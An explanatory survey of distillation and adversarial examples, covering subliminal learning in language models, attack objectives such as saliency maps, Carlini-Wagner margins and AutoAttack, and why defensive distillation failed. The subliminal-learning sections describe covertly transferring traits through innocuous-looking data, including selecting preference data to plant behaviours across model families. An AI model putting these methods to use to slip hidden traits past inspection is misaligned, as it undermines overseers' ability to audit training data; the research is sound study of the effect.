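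A student can also learn answers that its teacher has only memorised, which isn't always desirable. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. These networks memorise their examples long before they learn the rule. The researchers stopped training one teacher at the memorising stage and distilled it at a temperature of T = 10. With enough examples, the student correctly answered every sum that the teacher had memorised but that had been withheld from the student. It did no better than its teacher on new sums, even after training five times as long. At T = 0.1, students could learn the rule that their teacher had not.

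Very small probabilities seem to matter more here than they do for accuracy on photographs. Setting the smallest values in each soft label to zero made students worse on the hidden examples, whereas Tang and colleagues improved an ImageNet student by evening out the probabilities of the 500 least likely classes. These results are compatible because the exact probability of an unlikely class gives the student another equation constraining the teacher's weights, even if it reveals little about the photo.

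Behrens and Zdeborová also taught GPT-2, an early language model, to assign 6,000 sequences of random numbers to 1,000 random classes. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively. Guessing would give 0.1%. Teacher and student both started from a pretrained GPT-2, which may have helped. All these tests used synthetic data, so they don't show how much a student would recover from an ordinary commercial model.

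### Learning digits from noise

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher by training on outputs that appear unrelated to that trait. In their MNIST demonstration, the student's training data contains no digits.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated it 100 times:

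1. Give a network 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs that stand for nothing.
2. Train a teacher on labelled digits, using only the ten digit outputs in the loss.
3. Start a student from the same random weights the teacher started from.
4. Train the student on images of random noise to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs.

The student never saw a digit, a label or a digit score during training. It still averaged 55.3% accuracy on the test digits, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%.

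The explanation is a short argument about gradients. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights after one training step from the shared start. It points downhill on the digit loss. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the auxiliary outputs on a noise image change with each weight. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔ. The student is still at the starting point, and takes a gradient step to close that gap. With squared error and step size η, its step is ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is

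Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

So the student's step never points against the teacher's. If the overlap is positive, a small enough step also lowers the digit loss. The argument does not depend on what the image shows or what the outputs represent.

Suppose there are two weights and one auxiliary output, with Δ = (0.3, 0.1) and J = (1, −2). The teacher's step raises the auxiliary output by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η = 1, the student moves by 0.1 × (1, −2) = (0.1, −0.2). The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the overlap between their steps is still positive, at 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01.

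If the student and teacher start from different random weights, most of the gap between their outputs comes from the different starting points rather than from what the teacher learned, so closing it needn't help the student classify digits. Matching the auxiliary outputs also gives no gradient for the weights between the last hidden layer and the digit outputs, so those weights stay at their random starting values. The teacher's hidden layers learned features that work with digit-output weights that began at the teacher's own starting values, and a different random set would produce meaningless digit outputs from the same features.

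Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, measured how much the shared start matters, using a network with one hidden layer:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | 75.2% |
| Same start, training only the hidden layer | 73.1% |
| Different start | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Adding auxiliary outputs helped, but the benefit levelled off somewhere between five and ten outputs. Noise images also worked better than real MNIST digits. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the student learns from features in its images, since real digits have far more relevant features. Li and colleagues argue that noise activates a wider range of the network's features and so reveals more of what changed in the teacher.

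The gradient argument covers only one step, but real training takes hundreds. Kitkana and Arora found that the overlap between the auxiliary and digit gradients was positive on 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed the overlapping part from every step where it was positive, accuracy fell to 10.1%, yet the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the overlap causes the learning. The size of the drop is less informative, because they left the negative overlaps in place, which biased training against learning the digits.

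### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

The language-model version of the experiment replaces the auxiliary outputs with text. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard answers that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest, without the system prompt. The student then tends to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

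In Li and colleagues' replication with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the original model chose "cat" in 3.1% of answers. A student of an unprompted teacher chose it in 2.9%, and a student of a teacher prompted to love cats chose it in 91.1%.

These students see only the numbers the teacher wrote, but thousands of lists give a rough estimate of its probabilities.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in Qwen. It mostly fails when the teacher and student are different models. This suggests that the numbers don't carry a message any reader could decode, such as more nines because cats have nine lives, since a different model should be able to pick that up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers in each answer also destroys the effect.

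Hadley and Gultepe tested this more directly by adding random noise to the weights of the model that both teacher and student start from. Noise should weaken learned associations between animals and numbers but add accidental ones. The preference transferred 1.9 times as strongly as without noise in Gemma 2B, and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama 3.1 8B. This supports the explanation that accidental links in the shared weights transfer the preference, but doesn't prove that they are the only cause.

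### Token entanglement

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposes token entanglement as a possible link of this kind. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand final features, so the weight lists of some unrelated tokens must overlap. Features that raise the logit of "owl" then also raise the logit of another token, such as "087". This is the same side effect as headlights raising the score for "cat", except that the overlapping tokens needn't resemble each other.

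On this account, a teacher model that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student trained to write "087" more often also gives "owl" a higher score.

Zur and colleagues found that the numbers linked to an animal appeared more often in the lists from most teachers that loved that animal. They also raised Qwen's preference for cats from 1% to 90% without fine-tuning, by telling it "You love the number 23". When they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so improbable tokens carry only part of the signal.

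In 2026 Schrodi and colleagues reported strong evidence against entanglement as the main cause. Their central result, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), is that the preference still transfers when the student trains only on tokens that aren't entangled. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student stopped the transfer.

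The 2026 paper *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* offers some support for entanglement. A student's leaked preference grew with the overlap between output weight lists and disappeared when the researchers removed the overlap. But the preference was for a digit, whose nearest neighbours were mostly other numbers, so the test provides little evidence about a link between numbers and owls.

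Part of the dispute is about what a "link" between an animal and a number means. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) separates four meanings: their probabilities rise together, their output weights point in similar directions, the animal can be read from the model's internal state, or that state controls the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. Zur and colleagues' prompting result shows that naming a number can change the answer, but not that overlapping output weights cause the change.

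### Steering vectors and many weak correlations

Blank and colleagues found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar one. Cancelling the vector in the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the transfer, and cancelling the student's own vector removed more than half of the preference.

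Hadley and Gultepe found a matching vector in the student only when they had used a steering vector to create the teacher's preference. When they prompted the teacher instead, the student acquired the preference but showed no matching vector. The two teams used mostly different models and computed their vectors from different prompts, which may explain the different results.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a more general account that leaves out the network's internals. They assume that the log-probability of a response r to a prompt p, under a system prompt s, is approximately a product of two lists of numbers:

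log P(r | s, p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), φ(s)⟩

Here φ(s) depends only on the system prompt and ψ(p, r) only on the prompt and response. If v is the difference between φ for "You love owls" and φ for no system prompt, then

log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ ⟨ψ(p, r), v⟩

The left-hand side measures how much more likely the owl prompt makes a response. Its average over responses written under that prompt is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Each list of numbers therefore pushes slightly in the owl direction on average, and fine-tuning adds up these pushes. If each list is 1% more likely under the owl prompt, no reader could tell anything from a single list, but over 10,000 lists the log-ratios add up to about 100.

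The derivation also assumes that fine-tuning leaves ψ almost unchanged and that ψ is roughly the same in different models, as Syla and Li (2026) set out in lecture notes on the paper.

This account led Aden-Ali and colleagues to a new experiment. From an ordinary dataset of preferred and rejected answers, they kept the pairs for which a chosen system prompt would most strengthen a model's preference for the preferred answer. Students trained on a subset selected for "respond in Spanish" answered in Spanish, though the subset contained no Spanish. The subsets also produced the intended behaviour in students from other model families.

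### Failed replications

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the number-list effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training small additional matrices, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The preference transferred best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student said "wolf" in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%.

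Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students chose the target animal almost every time, whereas another study found no effect in that model. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and tuned the training settings for each model, which probably explains much of the difference. Training all the weights also produces the effect, given a suitable learning rate and far more data, up to a million lists. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, but it does depend on the training settings, and a failure to replicate it with 10,000 lists isn't good evidence that a model is immune.

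### When a different model learns the same thing

The log-linear account has trouble explaining why a number list written by one model usually doesn't teach another model to prefer owls. If ψ were the same in every model, the list should work across models. A plausible explanation is that models learn similar associations in ordinary language, because they all train on similar text, but different associations between random numbers and owls.

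*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that selected preference data transfer between models. The blog post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes moving positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. A student with unrelated weights can't be following its teacher's gradient from a shared start. The text must therefore carry something that both models respond to in the same way, much as two image classifiers both respond to the curve in a 2. Training a student from another family on the same data is a useful check on any claim of subliminal learning. If the trait still appears, accidental links in the teacher's weights are unlikely to explain it.

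## How are output scores used to shape crafted inputs?

An attacker changes an input in small steps and needs to tell whether each step helps. The predicted class is a poor guide because it stays the same until it flips, although some attacks use nothing else. The scores respond to almost every change, so most attacks combine them into one number, called the objective, and follow its gradient. Published objectives differ mainly in how they use the scores of the rejected classes.

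### The saliency map

Papernot and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, chose which pixels to change with a formula they called an adversarial saliency map. For a target class t and a pixel xᵢ, it uses two rates of change:

a = ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ and b = Σ_{j≠t} ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ

Suppose a pixel is brightened slightly, and let a be the rate at which the target class's score changes and b the rate at which the combined score of all the other classes changes. The pixel's value on the saliency map is a × |b| if a is positive and b is negative, and zero otherwise. A high value means that brightening the pixel raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes.

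Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack searches for pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but their sums are a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which gives a value of about 26.6.

Papernot and colleagues took the derivatives before softmax because softmax makes them extreme. Another good reason to do so is that probabilities sum to 1, so any gain for the target is matched by an equal total loss across the other classes. After softmax, b would therefore always equal −a, the map would reduce to a², and the rejected classes would add no information.

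In the three-feature network from earlier, brighter headlights raise both the cat and car logits by 3 per unit, so the map gives headlights a value of zero for the target "cat". It also gives fur a value of zero, because fur raises the cat logit by 4 but doesn't change the other two, so b = 0. This is a flaw in the formula, since adding fur is the most direct way to get this car classified as a cat. In a real network, derivatives are rarely exactly zero, so the flaw matters less.

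On MNIST, the attack reached the chosen target in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. The digits 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets, while 1 and 7 were hard. This is probably because the attack only brightened pixels, which adds strokes, and most digits have to lose strokes to become a 1.

### The margin over the best competing class

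Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the sum over all other classes with the strongest competitor. (They developed their attacks to break a defence called defensive distillation.) Their objective is

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ − zₜ, −κ )

The inner part of f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score. κ sets how far the target's score should rise above the others. The attack minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), where the first term is the squared size of the change and the constant c balances the two terms.

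The car seen from the front has logits of 9, 6 and 3 for car, cat and bicycle. If the target is cat, the highest-scoring other class is car and the margin is 9 − 6 = 3. If the target is bicycle, the margin is 9 − 3 = 6, and the cat logit doesn't affect it unless it exceeds the car logit.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST. The table lists the average size of the change to the image for three of them, where switching one pixel from black to white counts as 1. The success rate was 100% unless another figure is listed.

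| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Margin between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Margin between logits | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |

(The averages include only successful attempts, which is why the middle row seems to improve as the targets get harder.)

The last two rows use the same formula, so the difference comes from softmax. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, but its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. The gradient can therefore be about a million times smaller at the start than at the end, so no single value of c works well at both points.

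### Why the runner-up is usually the easiest target

By definition, the runner-up has the smallest logit gap to close. How far the input must move also depends on how quickly the gap shrinks. If the scores change in straight lines, the shortest distance from the predicted class y to a tie with class j is

distance = (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇(z_y − zⱼ)‖

In the three-feature network, the denominator is the length of the difference between two classes' weight lists. This length is 5 for car and cat and 3 for car and bicycle. The third photo in the table has feature values of 1.33 for wheels, 1 for lights and 0 for fur.

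| Photo | Logits (car, cat, bicycle) | Distance to cat | Distance to bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car from the front | 9, 6, 3 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Car from the side | 9, 3, 6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Third car | 7, 3, 4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The runner-up is the nearest class for the first two cars but not for the third. Bicycle has the smaller gap there, but its score and car's both depend on the wheels, so changing the wheels moves them together. In general, similarity to the top class makes a class more likely to be the runner-up, but it can also make the remaining gap harder to close. In a network close to neural collapse, any two weight lists are about equally far apart, so the gap alone determines which class is nearest in feature space.

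Carlini and Wagner found that the hardest target class needed about three times as large a change to the input as the easiest, but they didn't show that the easiest was the runner-up. Papernot and colleagues found that, across pairs of digits, the change needed to leave the original class varied much more than the further change needed to reach the target. The network's confidence in its top class may therefore matter as much as its ranking of the other classes.

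### The ratio loss in AutoAttack

A network can defeat some objectives simply by having very large logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain this with the gradient of the cross-entropy for the correct class y:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

If p_y is almost 1, every coefficient is almost zero. Multiplying the car's logits by 100 gives 900, 600 and 300. The network still predicts "car", but the probability of cat is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The attack then has no gradient to follow, although the adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. In one published defence for CIFAR-10, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made a standard attack much more effective.

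The margin between logits doesn't vanish in this way, but it still grows or shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another difference between logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the car seen from the front, the ratio is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5, and it remains −0.5 if we multiply all the logits by 100 or add 10 to each. The ratio lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image, and the goal of the attack is to raise it above zero. The third-largest logit matters because the ratio is closest to zero when the top two classes are nearly tied and the third is far behind.

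For a chosen target t, the numerator becomes z_y − zₜ, and the denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits. Without the change to the denominator, the ratio would stay at −1 whenever the target had the third-largest logit.

Croce and Hein tested the objectives on 43 networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel. With their improved search method, attacks reduced average accuracy to 54.00% using cross-entropy, 49.46% using the margin and 48.53% using the ratio. Most of the improvement over cross-entropy therefore came from comparing logits directly. The ratio's main advantage over the margin is reliability, since the margin was up to 21 points worse on some networks and never more than 5 points better.

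AutoAttack combines the cross-entropy and ratio attacks with two others. The ratio attack tries nine target classes for each image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class, so it doesn't depend on the highest-scoring wrong class being the easiest to reach. In tests on more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower in 13. It has since become the standard test on RobustBench, which had over 120 defended models when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) was written.

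### What the logits reveal about a perturbation

The scores can also help explain an attack after it has worked. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, split an adversarial example c into the image a and the added pattern b, and ran all three through the network separately. They measured how strongly the logits of a and b each correlated with those of c across all 1,000 classes.

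The method was first tested on sums of two ordinary photographs. In one case, the sum's logits had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photo and 0.19 with those of the other, and the network labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same label it gave the first photo. Across 1,000 pairs, the sum received the label of one of its two photos 445 times, and in 96% of those cases it was the photo whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's. This is good evidence that the logits of the rejected classes follow the content of the image instead of varying at random.

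A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that fools a network when added to most images. Zhang and colleagues took a photo and added a universal perturbation designed to produce the label "sea lion". The logits of the combined image correlated strongly with those of the pattern and hardly at all with those of the photo. They concluded that the pattern contains the dominant features and the photo acts like noise. By contrast, patterns made for a single image had logits that looked like those of noise, and the logits of the combined image still resembled the photo's, even though the top class had changed. These comparisons used one photo and one target class, with further cases in a supplement.

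Reconstructions from logits fit the second finding. Teterwak and colleagues fed their generator the logits of adversarial images. Logits from the robust classifier still produced recognisable pictures of the original scene, while those from the standard classifier preserved less of it, and one fire engine changed both colour and shape. An attack can therefore change the predicted class while much of the output still reflects the original photo, especially in a robust network.

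The "sea lion" features in a universal pattern are mostly specific to the network it was made for. A pattern made for VGG-16 made that network label 82.9% of images as sea lions. The same pattern changed the labels of 37% to 83% of images in four other networks, but they rarely changed to "sea lion", which was the label for only 13.7% of images in the closely related VGG-19 and at most 0.03% in the other three. If the pattern contained features that any classifier associates with sea lions, these networks should have given that label much more often.

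### Surrogates trained on dark knowledge

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, so researchers can craft it on a stand-in, called a surrogate, and test it on a network whose gradients they haven't used. In *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge*, Yang, Xiao and Yu (2022) argued that a surrogate trained on hard labels learns too little about an image's resemblance to other classes, so they trained surrogates on a teacher network's full output instead. The table shows the percentage of attacks made on a ResNet-18 that fooled each of two other networks on CIFAR-10.

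| Surrogate's training | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| Teacher's output | 74.1 | 68.2 |
| Teacher's output on mixed images | 90.7 | 87.8 |

Using the teacher's output alone made almost no difference, because the output on the teacher's own training images was nearly identical to the hard labels. CutMix created the mixed images by pasting a rectangle from one photo into another, which combines features of two classes. The teacher's output on these images is much less certain.

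In an ImageNet experiment, mixing the images wasn't enough by itself. Attacks made on a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way succeeded 60.4% of the time, averaged over nine networks. Training with CutMix and its usual labels, which divide the probability between the two classes by area, reduced the success rate to 52.0%. Using the teacher's output as the label for the mixed images raised the rate to 78.3%.

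The last two surrogates differed only in their labels, which is strong evidence that the teacher's output matters, but doesn't show which part of it does. The teacher's label also corrects the usual label when the pasted rectangle contains only background, and its confidence varies from image to image. Shuffling the wrong-class probabilities, as Furlanello's group did to study accuracy, would show how much of the gain depends on which wrong class gets which probability.

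### Do crafted inputs contain real features of the target class?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network learns any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people can't see. They said an attack replaces those faint patterns with ones typical of another class.

The paper defines useful and robust features for two classes, with labels y of +1 and −1. A feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robust if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image x, meaning E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

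To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a training image and choose a target class.
2. Change the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigns it to the target class.
3. Label the changed image as the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on normal images with correct labels.

The targets were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, such as giving every dog the target "cat". The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

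| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Fixed targets give the lowest accuracy but the best evidence that the network isn't relying on visible features. With random targets, a small part of the accuracy can come from visible features that the attack happened to strengthen, as Gabriel Goh showed. With fixed targets, a network that relied on visible features would label every dog in the test set "cat" and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing.

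Wallace (2019) replied in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations aren't necessary. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to label the 50,000 training images. He then kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy.

Wallace attributed this to distillation. The labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about that network even when they are all wrong. In a more extreme case, he used a digit classifier to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these photographs and their labels recognised 91.04% of real digits.

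Ilyas and colleagues replied by accepting the term "distillation" but arguing that it supports their view. Their experiment also worked when the new network had a different architecture, so the new network couldn't have copied the first one's weights. It could only have learned which features go with which class. For example, a half-trained network might link green backgrounds to frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that mistake learns the same link, which helps it recognise real frogs.

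Wallace showed that a network can learn from another network's mistakes on clean images, but this can't explain the result with fixed targets. Without the perturbations, that training set would just teach the network to label dogs as cats. The information that helped on normal images must have been in the changes to the pixels, or in how those changes combined with the image. The second possibility fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that a network responds to a perturbation made for one image as it would to noise when the perturbation is the only input.

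Preetum Nakkiran gave a counterexample to the broader claim. He constructed adversarial examples that fool the network they were made for but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that such examples exist and that vulnerability can have other causes. They also use the examples to argue against Wallace, because the labels on Nakkiran's examples match the original network's predictions, as Wallace's labels do, but training a new network on them doesn't make it behave like the original.

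Some crafted inputs contain features that predict the target class, while others exploit quirks of a single network. The evidence for predictive features is strongest for perturbations that transfer between networks. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the ones the original adversarial examples fooled most often.

People can sometimes see these features too. When Papernot and colleagues started their attack from a blank image, the images it produced for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable as those digits. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed the label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, they did much better than chance.

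### Different pictures with identical scores

An attacker can also change the picture while keeping every score the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, did this with a classifier that first turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. Running this step backwards recovers the image exactly. The classifier then uses some of the numbers, z_s, as the logits and discards the rest, z_n.

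To make a new picture, they took the logits from image A and the ignored numbers from image B, and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

The resulting image has exactly the logits of image A but looks like image B to a person. On ImageNet, all 1,000 class probabilities matched those of A. The network's error rate was 29.5%, similar to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting one image until its logits nearly matched those of another.

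For example, the three-feature network described earlier gave a car with fur on its seats the same three probabilities as the car seen from the front.

These pictures do not contradict the results of Teterwak and colleagues, who recovered recognisable photographs from logits. Their generator tended to produce likely images, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues combined logits with numbers that the classifier does not use, in pairings that would rarely occur in a real photograph.

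Cross-entropy allows such pictures because it doesn't require a network to use every feature that identifies a class. In one test, a second classifier given only the ignored numbers identified the class better than the logits did. In another, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet trained on these images classified them all correctly, but misclassified 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel. Adding a loss that penalises class information in the ignored numbers reduced the reversible network's error on test images without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

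A high score for "3" may mean only that one pixel is in the right place. Scores reflect the features that the network uses, which may not be the ones a person would look for. In ordinary photographs both kinds of features usually occur together, so an unusually high score for "cat" is reasonable evidence of something catlike. If someone could have crafted the image, even a perfect match across all 1,000 scores is not evidence of what it shows.

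## Did defences that reshape the output make networks robust?

Mostly, they did not. Many attacks follow the gradient of the scores, so a defence can stop them by changing how the scores respond to the input, even if just as many adversarial examples remain close to that input. Defensive distillation, the best-known defence of this kind, cut one attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45% in 2015. The next year, a modified version of the same attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. Other defences shrank or flattened the wrong-class scores, or trained several networks to produce different ones. Most of the robustness they first showed disappeared under stronger attacks.

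### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, used Hinton's recipe but kept the student the same size as the teacher, because they wanted resistance to attack instead of a smaller network:

1. Train a network on hard labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and save its outputs as soft labels.
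3. Train a second network with the same architecture on these soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

Their reason was that wrong-class probabilities carry information about the image. If someone writes a 7 so badly that it looks like a 1, the first network might give "7" a probability of 0.6 and "1" a probability of 0.4. A hard label would train the second network to give "7" a probability of 1, whereas the soft label also records that the image looks like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on soft labels to fit individual images less tightly, so that its output would change more gradually as an image was altered.

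They supported this with the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each probability changes with each pixel. With a temperature, the softmax derivative given earlier becomes

∂pᵢ/∂x = (pᵢ/T) (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

If the logits stay fixed, a higher temperature makes the output probabilities less sensitive to small changes in a pixel. The temperature goes back to 1 when the network is in use, but Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights. They presented this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

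They tested the defence with their own saliency-map attack, which could change up to 112 pixels or colour values. They took 100 test images from each dataset and, for each image, tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91.00 | 92.78 |
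| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67 | 67.00 |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

The defence barely changed accuracy at T = 20, which went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tested the defence against the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in one step along the gradient. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

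In the 2015 measurements, the network distilled at T = 100 had an average gradient smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The researchers took these tiny gradients as evidence of a smoother network. But they computed in 32-bit numbers, which can't represent a positive value below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. In hindsight the result looks like a warning, because numbers this close to the limit can also come from rounding.

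### Why the gradients vanished

During training at temperature T, the loss depends only on the logits divided by T, so a network trained at T = 100 must make its logits about 100 times larger to reach the usual confident probabilities. In Carlini and Wagner's own copy of the defence, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in the ordinary network.

Suppose an ordinary network's top logit is 5 above the runner-up's. Ignoring the other classes, the runner-up has a probability of 0.0067. After training at T = 100, the gap is about 500. During training, the logits are divided by 100, which brings the gap back to 5, so the probabilities look normal. In use, at T = 1, the runner-up's probability is about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸, which the computer stores as zero, as it does for any gap above about 104.

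When every wrong-class probability is zero, the gradients of the probabilities are zero too. Croce and Hein described the same gradient masking in networks with very large logits.

The factor of 1/T does not contribute to this. Making the logits 100 times larger also makes their rates of change 100 times larger, which cancels the factor during training, and at T = 1 the factor equals 1.

Enlarging the logits doesn't move the adversarial examples either. In the straight-line approximation, the distance to another class is the logit gap divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can shrink. If the gap is 5 and the rate is 10, the distance is 0.5. If both are 100 times larger, the distance is 500/1,000, which is still 0.5. The same is true without the approximation, because enlarging all the logits by the same factor never changes their order.

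### How attackers restored the gradients

An attacker who knows that a network was trained with defensive distillation can divide its logits by the distillation temperature T before applying softmax. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, using a modified saliency-map attack. They also changed the attack to compare the target class's gain with the other classes' loss by subtraction instead of multiplication. On MNIST at T = 100, the attack made the network output the target class 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image.

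The same attack succeeded against an undistilled network only 86% of the time, changing 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks, so the difference isn't evidence that distillation made the network weaker, but the results show no clear sign that distillation protected it.

Working with the logits directly isn't always enough. The original saliency map weights all changes in logits equally, so an attack that uses it may reject a useful pixel because that pixel also raises a very unlikely class's logit from −40 to −20, which has no practical effect on the probabilities. Enlarged logits make this problem worse.

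Carlini and Wagner later used the margin between logits, which avoids both problems. Their attack succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, under three measures of how much the input was changed. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency-map attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments, but the average distance to an adversarial example was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05).

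The attack made larger changes to the images with distillation than without it. For random targets, the average change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, an increase of about 80% on CIFAR-10. Distillation may therefore have had a small real effect, although Carlini and Wagner said it had "added almost no value". The effect would hardly matter in practice, because a change of 0.60 spread over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values is typically under 3 steps out of 255 for each value.

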